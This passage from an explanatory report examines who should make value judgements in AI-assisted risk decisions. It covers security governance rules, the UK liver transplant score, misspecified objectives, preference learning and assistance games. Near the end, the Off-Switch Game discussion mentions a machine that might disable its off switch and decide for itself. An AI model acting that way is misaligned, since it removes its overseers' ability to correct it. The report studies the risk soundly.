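The argument shows that somebody needs authority over this risk, but not that the chief executive has enough of it. The board gave her authority, but the patients on the ward may never have agreed to anything. People can also delegate their authority to software. When Microsoft's software blocks an account, it acts with the customer's authority even if all the customer's staff are asleep. If the executive approves a rule to lock any office worker's account above a probability of 0.09, she has made the value judgement and the software carries it out, but if she tells a model to do whatever it predicts she would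 want, she has delegated the judgement itself.

A critic could point out that executives often give human deputies instructions like this. The usual answer is that a deputy also holds a position, owes duties and can lose the job. That answer makes the argument from authority depend partly on accountability.

### What answering for a decision involves

A person who is accountable for a decision explains it to people who are entitled to ask for reasons and may reject them. A language model can also give reasons when asked, but the tests of small models suggested that these may not be the reasons behind its recommendation. A model's explanation also commits nobody to anything, whereas an executive can be held to the explanation she gives a board.

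Accountability also involves sanctions. The executive can lose her job or pay a fine, which gives her a reason to be careful. A developer can retrain a faulty model or withdraw it, but this is closer to repairing a machine than to penalising someone, and nobody has shown that the model loses anything by it. Finally, someone has to compensate the people harmed, apologise and change what went wrong. A model might help change a procedure, but it has no money and cannot owe a debt, so the hospital or the vendor has to pay.

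If a system makes the decision, it may be unclear who should do these things. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, which is fair only if they could have predicted and controlled its behaviour. A machine that learns from experience may do things that neither of them could have foreseen. It would be unjust to blame them and pointless to blame the machine, so Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

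The philosopher Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that the technology does not make the gap inevitable. People decide whether to use a machine they cannot fully predict, and they can decide who will answer for it. A ship's captain answers for some crew mistakes she could not have foreseen, because she accepted that responsibility when she took command.

Johnson's reply works well for compensation and for many sanctions, which people can assign in advance, but less well for explanations, because someone who agreed to take the blame for a system may not know why it did what it did. Supporters of human judgement can add that an executive who chose the cost ratio herself can explain why she considered a missed takeover ten times as bad as a needless lockout, even if she doesn't know how the model arrived at a probability of 0.2.

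### How security rules assign the decision

Security organisations already have rules about who accepts a risk. The US government's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2018) gives the decision to a senior manager called the authorizing official. Whoever is responsible for a computer system gathers the security assessments and the plans for fixing known weaknesses. The authorizing official considers how the remaining risk could harm the organisation's work, its reputation and people, then either allows the system to operate on stated conditions or refuses. Security staff can say whether they think the risk is acceptable, but NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) describes this as input to the official's decision.

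The official may appoint a representative to do nearly all the everyday work, but the representative cannot make the authorization decision or sign the document. NIST writes that accepting the risk "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization", and federal agencies may give the official's role only to government personnel. The rule against delegation mentions officials, not software. Still, if the official's own representative may not accept a risk, a program probably may not either.

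NIST does give software a large supporting role, encouraging agencies to use automated tools to assemble the evidence and keep it current. It even mentions an "automated authorization decision" for systems that an agency monitors continuously instead of authorising until a fixed date, where a tool may pass on the conditions of the authorisation. The official must still review the evidence at set intervals, and remains accountable for "explicitly understanding and accepting the risk".

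The official authorises a whole system, such as the network of infusion pumps, and analysts then make many smaller decisions within the conditions, so the framework does not require a senior manager to approve every alert. The framework is still in use, and NIST (2026) directed readers to it in June when releasing new guidance on security plans.

In the European Union, Article 20 of the *NIS 2 directive* (2022) requires the management bodies of organisations in sectors such as energy and health to approve the organisation's measures for managing cybersecurity risk and oversee how staff carry them out. Member states must ensure that management bodies can be held liable if the organisation breaks the directive's rules on those measures, although national law still governs the liability of public servants and elected officials. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises that individual managers could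 be personally liable. The directive also requires members of management bodies to take training, which suggests that their approval is not meant to be a formality.

Unlike NIST, Article 20 does not explicitly ban delegation. Managers can leave the design and operation of the measures to specialists or software, but they must approve and oversee the measures themselves. They approve the measures as a whole, so the article does not settle who may decide to leave one flaw unpatched until Sunday.

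Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) do deal with individual risks. ISO's risk management vocabulary defines a risk owner as a person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. ISO/IEC 27001, its standard for managing information security, requires risk owners to approve the plan for dealing with their risks and to accept any remaining risk. In practice the risk owner is usually a named person, but an "entity" could also be a committee or a department. Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor Article 20 bans delegation as explicitly as NIST does.

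Many practitioners agree with the principle behind these rules. In an article for ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors and security specialists, the head of a security consultancy wrote that AI "should not be making business decisions for the organization". One of his reasons is that AI can handle routine and moderately complex work but not senior decisions. This reason is based on what AI could do in 2025 and gets weaker as systems improve. He also writes that risk decisions need "consensus, capital, and professional buy-in". This reason should remain valid for longer, since colleagues may refuse to commit money and staff to a decision unless the person who made it had the standing to do so.

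### The objection that a signature can be empty

None of these texts stops an official from signing whatever a model recommends. Absolute Security, a consultancy that advises companies on the NIS 2 directive, describes clients who want to reduce the directive to a checklist and "an annual tick-box moment", and others who try to remove the liability with insurance and disclaimers. The firm has an interest in finding these responses inadequate, but NIST similarly warns in a footnote to its framework that authorizing officials may take a narrow view and not fully understand the risks their decisions create for the whole organisation.

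AI could make this much worse. Suppose a model recommends that the hospital leave 300 flaws unpatched for another month and writes a fluent paragraph in support of each recommendation. The official has two hours to review them, which is 24 seconds per flaw, and she approves them all. Although she signed the decision, the model's default weighting determined which risks the patients bear.

An empty signature weakens the three arguments to different degrees. A value judgement has still been made, as Rudner would expect, but it came from the model's weighting. The official has formally exercised her authority, much as people are usually bound by a contract they signed without reading, but she chose only to trust the model. The board can still dismiss her, and the hospital can still compensate anyone who is hurt. But if a patient's family asks why the pump was unpatched, she can say only that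 she followed the model's recommendation. She can be punished for a decision she cannot explain, which is very close to the injustice that Matthias described.

The objection fails only if the person who signs can see the value judgement, so a recommendation to wait must state the trade-off, such as three more days of exposure against eleven cancelled operations. She also needs enough time to think about it, some information that did not come from the model, and the freedom to refuse. If the hospital would blame her for a disaster after she overruled the model but excuse her for one after she followed it, she will learn to follow it. Her judgement also has to change the outcome at least occasionally. Studies of human oversight, discussed later in this report, address whether reviewers behave like this in practice.

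The hospital could make her workload manageable by asking her to approve rules instead of individual cases. An official could discuss every row of CISA's decision tree with her staff in an afternoon and then explain any outcome it produced. She would still need analysts to bring her the cases that the rules handle badly, such as the possible leak of six patients' psychiatric records.

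## The view that machines should estimate and people should set priorities

An official who approves the rows of a decision tree in advance judges the stakes once and leaves individual cases to her staff and their software. Some people would organise every risk decision this way. The system estimates how likely each outcome is, people decide beforehand how much each outcome matters, and a fixed rule combines the two, as in SSVC. For the sign-in tool, the company would record its ratio of ten to one and use the formula to set the threshold. It could later revise the ratio without changing the model.

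People who want an accountable person behind each decision can accept much of this view, since somebody still has to answer for the ratio. They disagree with it about whether someone needs to look at each case. The view also depends on the claim that a machine can produce the estimate without making value judgements.

### Jeffrey's reply to Rudner

In a 1956 reply to Rudner, Jeffrey argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and that the people who act on those probabilities should judge what is at stake.

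Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, retells Jeffrey's example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a veterinarian whether to give it to a monkey. If the chance of active virus is one in a thousand, the veterinarian might reasonably go ahead and the doctor might reasonably refuse, so a laboratory that declares the batch "safe" or "unsafe" for everyone will serve one of them badly. If the laboratory reports the probability instead, each can weigh it against what they stand to lose.

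Jeffrey's point was about knowledge as well as the proper role of scientists. Scientists do not know who will use their findings or for what, so they cannot work out how serious an error would be. The makers of a security tool are in the same position because they do not know which of a customer's accounts belong to clinicians in mid-shift.

Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about that probability, but not everyone has been persuaded. A bookmaker who offers odds of four to one has a degree of confidence in the horse, and it is a stretch to say that he has also accepted a theory about his odds. Later philosophers developed a better objection contained in Rudner's reply, which is that somebody had to make choices to arrive at the number.

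### The 1983 separation of assessment from management

The US National Research Council gave regulators similar advice in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Congress had asked for the study after years of disputes over suspected carcinogens, in which critics accused agencies of adjusting the science to suit rules they already wanted. The council's committee divided the work into risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment means establishing whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the substance people are exposed to, and how large the risk is. Risk management means deciding what to do about that risk, considering costs, technical feasibility and public concerns.

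The committee advised against moving risk assessment into a separate organisation, although people often remember its report as a demand to separate scientists from officials. It wanted agencies to keep assessment and policymaking distinct in their reasoning and documents, so that an outsider could see where one ended and the other began. It also acknowledged that assessors face choices the evidence does not settle, such as whether to count benign tumours in laboratory animals, or how to use the effects of the high doses given to animals to estimate the effects of the low doses people encounter. It recommended written guidelines so that agencies would make these choices openly and before the next controversial chemical came up for review.

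The arrangement appeals to regulators because a company that objects to a rule has to say whether it disputes the estimate or the priority, and a minister can defend the priority without expertise in toxicology. Engineers like it because they can check a forecast against later events, whereas no later event can show that ten to one was the right ratio. One good forecast can also serve customers as different as the design studio and the hospital.

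### Value judgements inside the estimate

Heather Douglas challenged this view in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using research on whether dioxins cause cancer as her main case. Different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Calling too many of these cancerous may cause needless regulation, while calling too few may leave people exposed. The pathologists' decisions are already in the data when a toxicologist calculates a probability, and an official who receives that probability cannot remove them.

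To train the sign-in tool, somebody had to label past sign-ins as takeovers or as innocent, and some of them will have been unclear. If the labellers counted every unclear case as a takeover, the tool will report higher probabilities of takeover. A customer who then treats a missed takeover as ten times as bad as a false alarm is unknowingly adding its own caution to the labellers'.

This will matter more in some cases than in others. Karaca notes that when the philosopher Eric Winsberg made a similar argument about climate models, Wendy Parker replied that he had exaggerated how much social values influence the estimates. Labellers could measure the influence in their own case by training the tool twice, first counting the unclear sign-ins as takeovers and then counting them as innocent. If the probabilities hardly change, the customer has little reason to worry about how those sign-ins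 were labelled.

Karaca's own argument concerns binary classifiers, which sort cases into two groups, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who will not. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier to make the total penalty for its mistakes as small as possible, so its builders have to decide how large a penalty each kind of mistake carries. A bank that is eager to lend will set a high penalty for turning away a good customer, while a cautious bank will set a high penalty for lending to a bad one. The two banks will get different classifiers from the same records. Suppose a security company is choosing between two versions of a classifier for sign-ins:

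| Version | Takeovers missed | Honest users locked out | Total penalty at one to one | Total penalty at ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 18 | 90 |
| B | 2 | 40 | 42 | 60 |

Training produces A when both errors carry equal penalties, and B when a missed takeover counts as much as ten lockouts. Elkan pointed out that builders who don't specify penalties get equal ones by default. Equal penalties are an especially bad choice when the danger is rare. If one sign-in in 100 is a takeover, a tool that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time but misses every takeover.

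Karaca adds that the people who build a classifier are usually not the people who decide whether to use it, and the two groups may have different values. A hospital that buys version A cannot turn it into version B by rewriting its security policy.

Someone who shares Jeffrey's view would answer that, instead of selling either version, the company should train a classifier that outputs probabilities and let each customer apply a threshold. This reply addresses a good part of Karaca's argument, because his example is a model that outputs only yes or no. But builders still have to choose a measure of error for training the probabilities, and a model that cannot be accurate everywhere will tend to be most accurate where that measure rewards it. Customers also need the probabilities to be reliable, and in Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation of security alerts they were very inaccurate before correction.

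The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson goes further, arguing in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that no learning algorithm could be free of values even in principle. Sterkenburg sets out her reasoning in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft posted on the PhilSci Archive in December 2025. Any set of data fits many different general rules, so a learning algorithm needs assumptions that go beyond the data. Johnson argues that even assumptions meant to serve the truth, such as a preference for simple rules or for rules that agree with accepted theory, cannot be cleanly separated from social values. Her example is a sleeping drug whose trials treated the male body as the standard case. This assumption was simple, but it ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, and women took doses that were too high.

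Sterkenburg thinks this argument is too hasty. Values lie behind every algorithm in the trivial sense that people start a machine-learning project because they want something. He finds it more useful to ask what reasons support a particular design choice, and many of the reasons in machine-learning textbooks do concern accuracy and truth. Still, he accepts Johnson's conclusion, because he thinks engineers inevitably make other value judgements when they put the textbook principles into practice.

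This conclusion is reasonable, and it damages the division of labour less than it may seem to. If engineers can justify most of a tool's design on grounds of accuracy, critics have to identify the specific choice that introduced someone's priorities and show that it changes decisions. Critics found such a choice in the UK's system for allocating donated livers.

### A liver score with a five-year horizon

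The UK has fewer donated livers than patients who need them. *Liver Transplantation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* says that scientific facts alone cannot settle who should come first, and lists three principles for deciding. Urgency favours the patient most likely to die without a transplant, utility favours the one likely to do best after it, and benefit favours the one for whom it makes the most difference. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a UK simulation compared all three with the existing system. In the simulation, allocating livers by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life, and the UK adopted this principle.

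The new scheme began in March 2018. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation, says in *National Liver Offering Scheme* that it expected the change to add years of life and reduce deaths among people waiting. Most livers from donors who have died through loss of brain function now go to named adults across the country, in order of their Transplant Benefit Score. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes two statistical models behind the score. One predicts how long a patient will survive on the waiting list, and the other predicts how long the patient will survive after a transplant. The score is roughly the difference between the two predictions in days.

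People chose the aim, to gain as much life as possible, and the models supplied the estimates, which looks like the recommended division of labour. But the models counted only the first five years. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient groups, explains that the designers lacked longer-term data when they set up the scheme, and that the limit makes the models underestimate the benefit to younger people.

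The groups quote researchers who modelled the score using records of 1,808 patients from Scotland's transplant unit. By the usual measures of liver disease, the younger and older patients were equally ill. Their median predictions and scores were very different:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
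| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

No patient can be credited with more than five years, or about 1,826 days. Suppose a 30-year-old would live another 30 years with a new liver and a 65-year-old another 12. If their survival without a transplant matched the table, the transplant would give the younger patient nearly 28 extra years and the older one about 11. But both do about equally well in the first five years after surgery, so the older patient ranks higher because she would die sooner without a transplant.

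Not forecasting beyond the available data is good statistical practice, but in this case it also meant that the scheme gave no weight to any year of life after the fifth. A technical limit made that value judgement the scheme's default, even if no official believed that those years didn't matter.

The horizon explains only part of the gap. Nearly all the difference in the table comes from predicted survival without a transplant. If older patients do die that much sooner, putting them first may save lives now, and some people would defend that even knowing what younger patients lose later. If the prediction is wrong, part of the gap is a mistake. The researchers warned about both biases in the waiting-list data and the short follow-up. A 35-year-old who sees a score of 706 cannot tell how much of it reflects her chances, how much is error and how much comes from the decision to stop counting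 after five years.

TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Those affected included people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. The score also left out quality of life. One patient told the charities that constant itching from another liver disease had made it almost impossible to sleep or work, though itching has little effect on predicted survival.

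Many of these patients did not know what was holding them back. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* describes a November 2023 *Financial Times* investigation into the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She learned of the score by accident, and her own liver doctors knew very little about it.

The old system may not have been better. AI Snake Oil also reports that follow-up studies found the new one saves more lives. The official monitoring figures are less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10–11% before the scheme and between 6% and 12% in the periods since, which include the pandemic. Because these figures are raw, they cannot show what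 would have happened under the old rules.

NHS Blood and Transplant responded by updating the score's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero, although that factor was statistically significant in the models for patients without cancer. It also adjusted the scheme after an unintended effect on people with liver cancer. In 2025 a committee reviewed the whole scheme, and British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to say whether the scheme should change.

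PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's reply to a draft of the committee's report, lists the committee's recommendations. The new score should be based on need, include quality of life, and not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients should be able to appeal, and a public tool should let people calculate their own scores. The charity supported all of this but complained that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. He named two people to lead that work, including Ian Rowe, who had co-written some of the published criticism of the score.

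### What happens to a priority that nobody lists

The liver score left out patients' misery, so misery didn't affect the score, without anyone having to decide that it was unimportant. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied this kind of omission mathematically. They imagined a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine instructed to increase only some of them, and asked what happens if the machine keeps increasing those.

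Suppose a hospital's technicians have ten hours a week to divide between patching computers and maintaining clinical equipment. The hospital needs both, so let the value of a week's work be the hours of patching multiplied by the hours of maintenance. The program that schedules the technicians has instructions to increase patching but none about maintenance.

| Hours of patching | Hours of upkeep | Value to the hospital |
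|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first the program does well, because the hospital had been neglecting its patches. Moving three hours from upkeep to patching raises the value from 16 to 25. A manager who reviewed the trial at that point would probably extend it. But the program's instructions count every further hour of patching as an improvement, so it keeps moving hours until none are left for upkeep and the equipment stops working.

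Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this. Adding attributes to the list does not remove the problem as long as the list still omits something the person cares about. Under some further conditions, the person's overall welfare can fall without limit, however much the listed attributes improve.

The proof requires that the person value every attribute, including those omitted from the machine's list, and always prefer more of each to less. The attributes must compete for limited resources, so that the machine can eventually improve the listed attributes only by reducing others. The machine must be able to make these trades and must continue as long as any improvement is possible. For welfare to fall without limit, losses in the omitted attributes must also be able to outweigh any gains in the listed ones.

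Few risk tools in use come close to meeting all of the theorem's conditions. CISA's decision tree only recommends one of four responses. The liver score only ranks patients, and it does not control every liver. Transplant centres still choose who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, and these made up about a quarter of UK liver transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members, because doctors could use them to help patients whom the score disadvantaged. The priority that the score omitted could still affect who got a liver, partly because the score did not allocate all of them. An agent that could reschedule staff, take machines offline and move money would come much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, so an incomplete list of priorities would be more dangerous.

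### Publishing, testing and revising the weights

Defenders of the division of labour can accept most of these criticisms. Their view requires only that people can see and change the important value judgements in an estimate, not that the estimate is perfectly free of values. They propose publishing the weights, trying several sets of them and revising them on a schedule.

Publishing a rule lets people object to it. The liver scheme sends 10% of the livers in its main pathway at random to patients with unusual conditions, including some whose main problem is severe itching, and anybody can argue that the figure should be 15%. The UK's rules for hearts were similarly explicit. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children used to rank behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over, and that NHS Blood and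 Transplant reversed this after pressure from doctors and families. The five-year limit was harder to challenge because it looked like a statistical detail. Designers therefore need to publish the weights and also state what the target leaves out, in words that a patient can follow. The seven patient groups asked for something very similar.

Testing several sets of weights shows which disagreements affect decisions. A company could rerun last month's sign-ins with a missed takeover counted as 5, 10 and 20 times as bad as a lockout. The estimated probability of takeover at which an account locks would then be about 0.17, 0.09 and 0.05. An account at 0.2 would lock under all three weights and one at 0.03 would stay open, so people need to debate only the accounts between 0.05 and 0.17. If a language model does the scoring, the company also has to check that the model follows the ratio it is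 given, which later experiments in this report examine.

A test can still miss the problem if it uses the same measures as the system. The simulation that favoured transplant benefit compared the principles by deaths on the waiting list and years of life gained, so it could not have revealed a patient who had become unable to work. Testing horizons of five, ten and twenty years and showing the results by age would have helped. The longer forecasts would have been less reliable, but the designers would have seen from them that the choice of horizon decided who came first.

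Revision has the best theoretical support of the three. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a person who keeps updating the machine's list can avoid the losses that a fixed list causes. In the hospital example, a manager who notices broken equipment after the second month can add upkeep to the program's instructions. This works only if she notices the harm while she can still undo it. The liver scheme's effect on younger patients took years to become a public issue, and some of them will have died or become too ill for surgery by then.

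Revisions can also go wrong. In September 2019, when NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes, an untested change was accidentally included in the liver scheme and altered how many patients appeared as named candidates. Staff removed it eight days later. An organisation that plans to correct its weights as it learns therefore needs to test each new version and limit what the software can do between reviews.

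## The view that systems can learn or ask what people care about

An organisation that writes down its priorities in advance may leave one out, as the designers of the liver score left out years of itching and lost sleep. Some researchers would rather build systems that keep finding out what people care about. They treat a missing priority, much like a missing staff rota, as information the system lacks but could get.

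An analyst who joins the hospital doesn't know how many interrupted drug orders its managers would accept to prevent one break-in. Six months later she can usually tell which requests they will approve, because she has read old tickets, sat in meetings, made a few mistakes and asked questions. What her managers care about is a fact about them, and it can be inferred from what they do and say. They may never have put a number on it, but their decisions to lock some accounts and leave others open imply one. Software can read every ticket the hospital has kept and ask forty managers the same question in an afternoon.

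### Inferring a cost ratio from past decisions

A system can run the threshold formula backwards. It estimates the probability of danger in each past case, notes what the person did, and looks for the point at which she switched from one action to the other. Suppose that the hospital's security staff handled these sign-ins before they had a tool to advise them:

| Probability of a takeover | What the staff did |
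|---|---|
| 0.04 | Left the account open |
| 0.08 | Left the account open |
| 0.15 | Locked it |
| 0.40 | Locked it |

Their threshold lies between 0.08 and 0.15, so they consider a missed takeover roughly 6 to 12 times as bad as a needless lockout. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives a formula for how many decisions a system needs to see. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the system would need about 185 decisions to place the threshold within 0.02 of its true value with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many cases fell near the threshold, it would need ten times as many decisions.

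Obvious cases don't reveal how people weigh competing values, because people decide them the same way whatever relative weight they give each value. Laidlaw and Russell proved that no method can overcome this limit. In their example, nobody would quarantine a traveller after a perfectly accurate test showed that she didn't have a dangerous disease. But if she has symptoms and no test result, people's decisions about whether to quarantine her reveal how they weigh public health against freedom of movement.

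The method can still work when people ignore some of the available information. An emergency doctor under pressure, for example, might decide from blood pressure and heart rate alone. If the system knows this, it can recover her cost ratio about as easily as before. If it doesn't know which information she ignores, it needs to observe more decisions, and halving the margin of error can take four times as many instead of twice as many. In either case, the system must already have sound probabilities and the doctor must be trying to minimise her expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that these conditions may not hold in practice.

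Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to sequences of actions, inferring a person's goals from what they do over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. But a hospital decides what to do about its infusion pumps only a few times a year, which provides much less data than people's daily route choices, and the reason for a decision may be a promise that isn't recorded in any log.

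More history may not help either. Suppose two accounts of a person's priorities fit her entire record equally well but recommend different actions. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that any procedure using only the record will be wrong at least half the time under at least one of the two accounts, however long the record gets. A reliable statement from the person can show which account is correct.

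### Learning from comparisons

A system can invent informative cases instead of waiting for them to occur. It might ask a manager whether she would rather have one takeover or five needless lockouts. If she chooses the lockouts, the system raises the number of lockouts and asks again. If she still prefers the lockouts at eight but not at twelve, she considers one takeover as bad as somewhere between eight and twelve lockouts.

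People are not perfectly consistent, so developers usually treat each choice as noisy evidence. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives every option a score, s, and assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If a manager chooses one patching plan over another three times out of four, the gap between the plans' scores is about 1.1. Developers of language models also infer scores from choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit scores to those choices, then train the model to favour answers that would score well.

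*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that comparisons reveal only the differences between such scores, and only for the kinds of option that people compared. Managers' comparisons of plans for office computers therefore indicate little about what they would prefer for pumps. People may also misjudge choices that are only described to them, which Laidlaw and Russell cite as a reason to observe real decisions. For example, a manager who accepts "eight lockouts" on a form might reconsider after a night of calls from the ward.

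### Uncertainty as a reason to ask

The system can also ask the manager what she wants, but a tool that asked about every account would be useless. The system needs a way to tell when a question is worth interrupting her.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a framework for this that researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what she wants, but the machine starts with only a set of possibilities and a probability for each, which it revises as it observes her actions. The machine is meant to serve her rather than copy her goals, so a robot that watches her make coffee every morning should learn to get coffee for her, not for itself.

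The person has a reason to teach the machine, because both players gain when it learns. In one of the researchers' examples, a person makes two items of office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that assumed she had simply made what she valued most would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses only 0.02, and the robot can infer that she has almost no preference and make 50 of each, worth 50.

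A system can use the same kind of reasoning to decide when to ask. Suppose a system that schedules patches is 70% sure that a server's owner prefers to patch now rather than on Sunday. A wrong choice has a loss of 10, and asking has a loss of 1. Acting on the guess has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the system should ask.

| Confidence in the guess | Expected loss from acting on it | Loss from asking | Better choice |
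|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 1 | Ask |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1 | Act |

If the system is right 95% of the time, as it claims, the owner loses less from one mistake in 20 decisions (10) than from answering 20 questions (20). But if it claims 95% confidence and is right only 70% of the time, the expected loss per decision is 3. Asking would correct the mistakes and reduce that loss to 1, but the system doesn't ask because it is overconfident.

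*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a machine that can act at once, propose the action and wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. If the person judges her own interests perfectly and waiting has no downside, proposing is never worse than the alternatives, because she will block only actions that would harm her. If the machine assigns some probability to the action helping her and some to it harming her, proposing is strictly better. A machine built this way has an incentive to accept correction even if nobody programmed it to obey.

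That reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain or the person's judgement gets worse. For example, the researchers say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Suppose the server's owner answers in a hurry and is wrong one time in five. Asking her then has an expected loss of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, the same as guessing. Designers can't solve this by making machines uncertain about everything, because a machine that is too uncertain becomes useless. In the researchers' calculations, the machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. They also warn that a machine with other sources of information might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

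The patching example also relies on value judgements for its figures of 10 for a wrong choice and 1 for asking. The system needs these figures before it can tell whether to ask about values, so somebody has to supply at least rough ones. If a wrong choice were rated 100, even a system that was 95% sure should ask.

Supporters of the argument from authority will also find this kind of deference too weak, because it ends once the machine is confident enough.

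Researchers have made progress in scaling up the game. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons in a small grid, while its own environment has about 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game that learn to earn about 63% of what the best pair of strategies would earn. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

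*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows the objective, and a faster algorithm does not help a person who has not worked out what she wants. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which preferences a person has is different from being unsure whether any single scale could represent them. If some values have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, there is no such scale for the machine to estimate. The hospital's managers still have to patch or wait, but if they form an answer only when asked, they may give a different one next month. A later section covers experiments on how well elicitation and clarifying questions work.

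### Indifference or neglect

Even when a firm's priorities are settled, they can be hard to infer from its behaviour, because organisations often fail to do what they want. For example, a firm might leave a known flaw on one of its servers for a year despite wanting to fix it.

| What the firm wants | How well it pursues this | What a helpful system should do |
|---|---|---|
| To spend its time on other things, because it doesn't mind a break-in on this server | Well | Leave the server alone |
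| To keep intruders out | Badly, because nobody is in charge of the server and the reminders go unread | Patch it |

The firm's behaviour is the same in both rows. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which represents how she turns her wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Without an assumption about her competence, a system that acts for her cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

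The simplest explanations of the firm's behaviour are useless here, even though scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. One is that the firm wants to do exactly what it does and always succeeds. Another is that it wants nothing and would behave this way regardless. A realistic explanation has to specify which biases the firm has, how strong they are and when they apply, so it is probably much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this difference in length but do not prove it. They also show that reversing both what the firm wants and how it acts on its wants adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. For example, a firm that patches promptly might want security and be competent, or it might want break-ins and reliably do the opposite of what would cause them. The second explanation is absurd, but neither the behaviour nor a preference for simplicity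 rules it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob bets very confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards probably beat his. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. These opposite aims lead to the same decision.

Asking people what they care about does not entirely avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour that the system has to interpret. A manager who says that security comes first may mean it, or may have learned that auditors like to hear it. The system still needs an assumption about when people's statements are reliable.

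### What modest assumptions buy and what they cost

Armstrong and Mindermann did not think their result was a reason to despair. People judge one another's aims and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. Developers could build some of these "normative assumptions" into a system.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tested a method that assumes the system knows what a person wants in some tasks. The system learns from those tasks how she tends to go wrong, and uses this to interpret her behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a firm takes a year to patch one of its servers. The firm surely wants to protect its payroll server, so if it takes months to patch that one too, slow patching is a habit, and the year's delay on the other server is weak evidence of indifference.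 If it patches the payroll server within two days, indifference becomes more plausible. This inference depends on the firm being about equally competent with both servers, which may be false if a different team runs each one.

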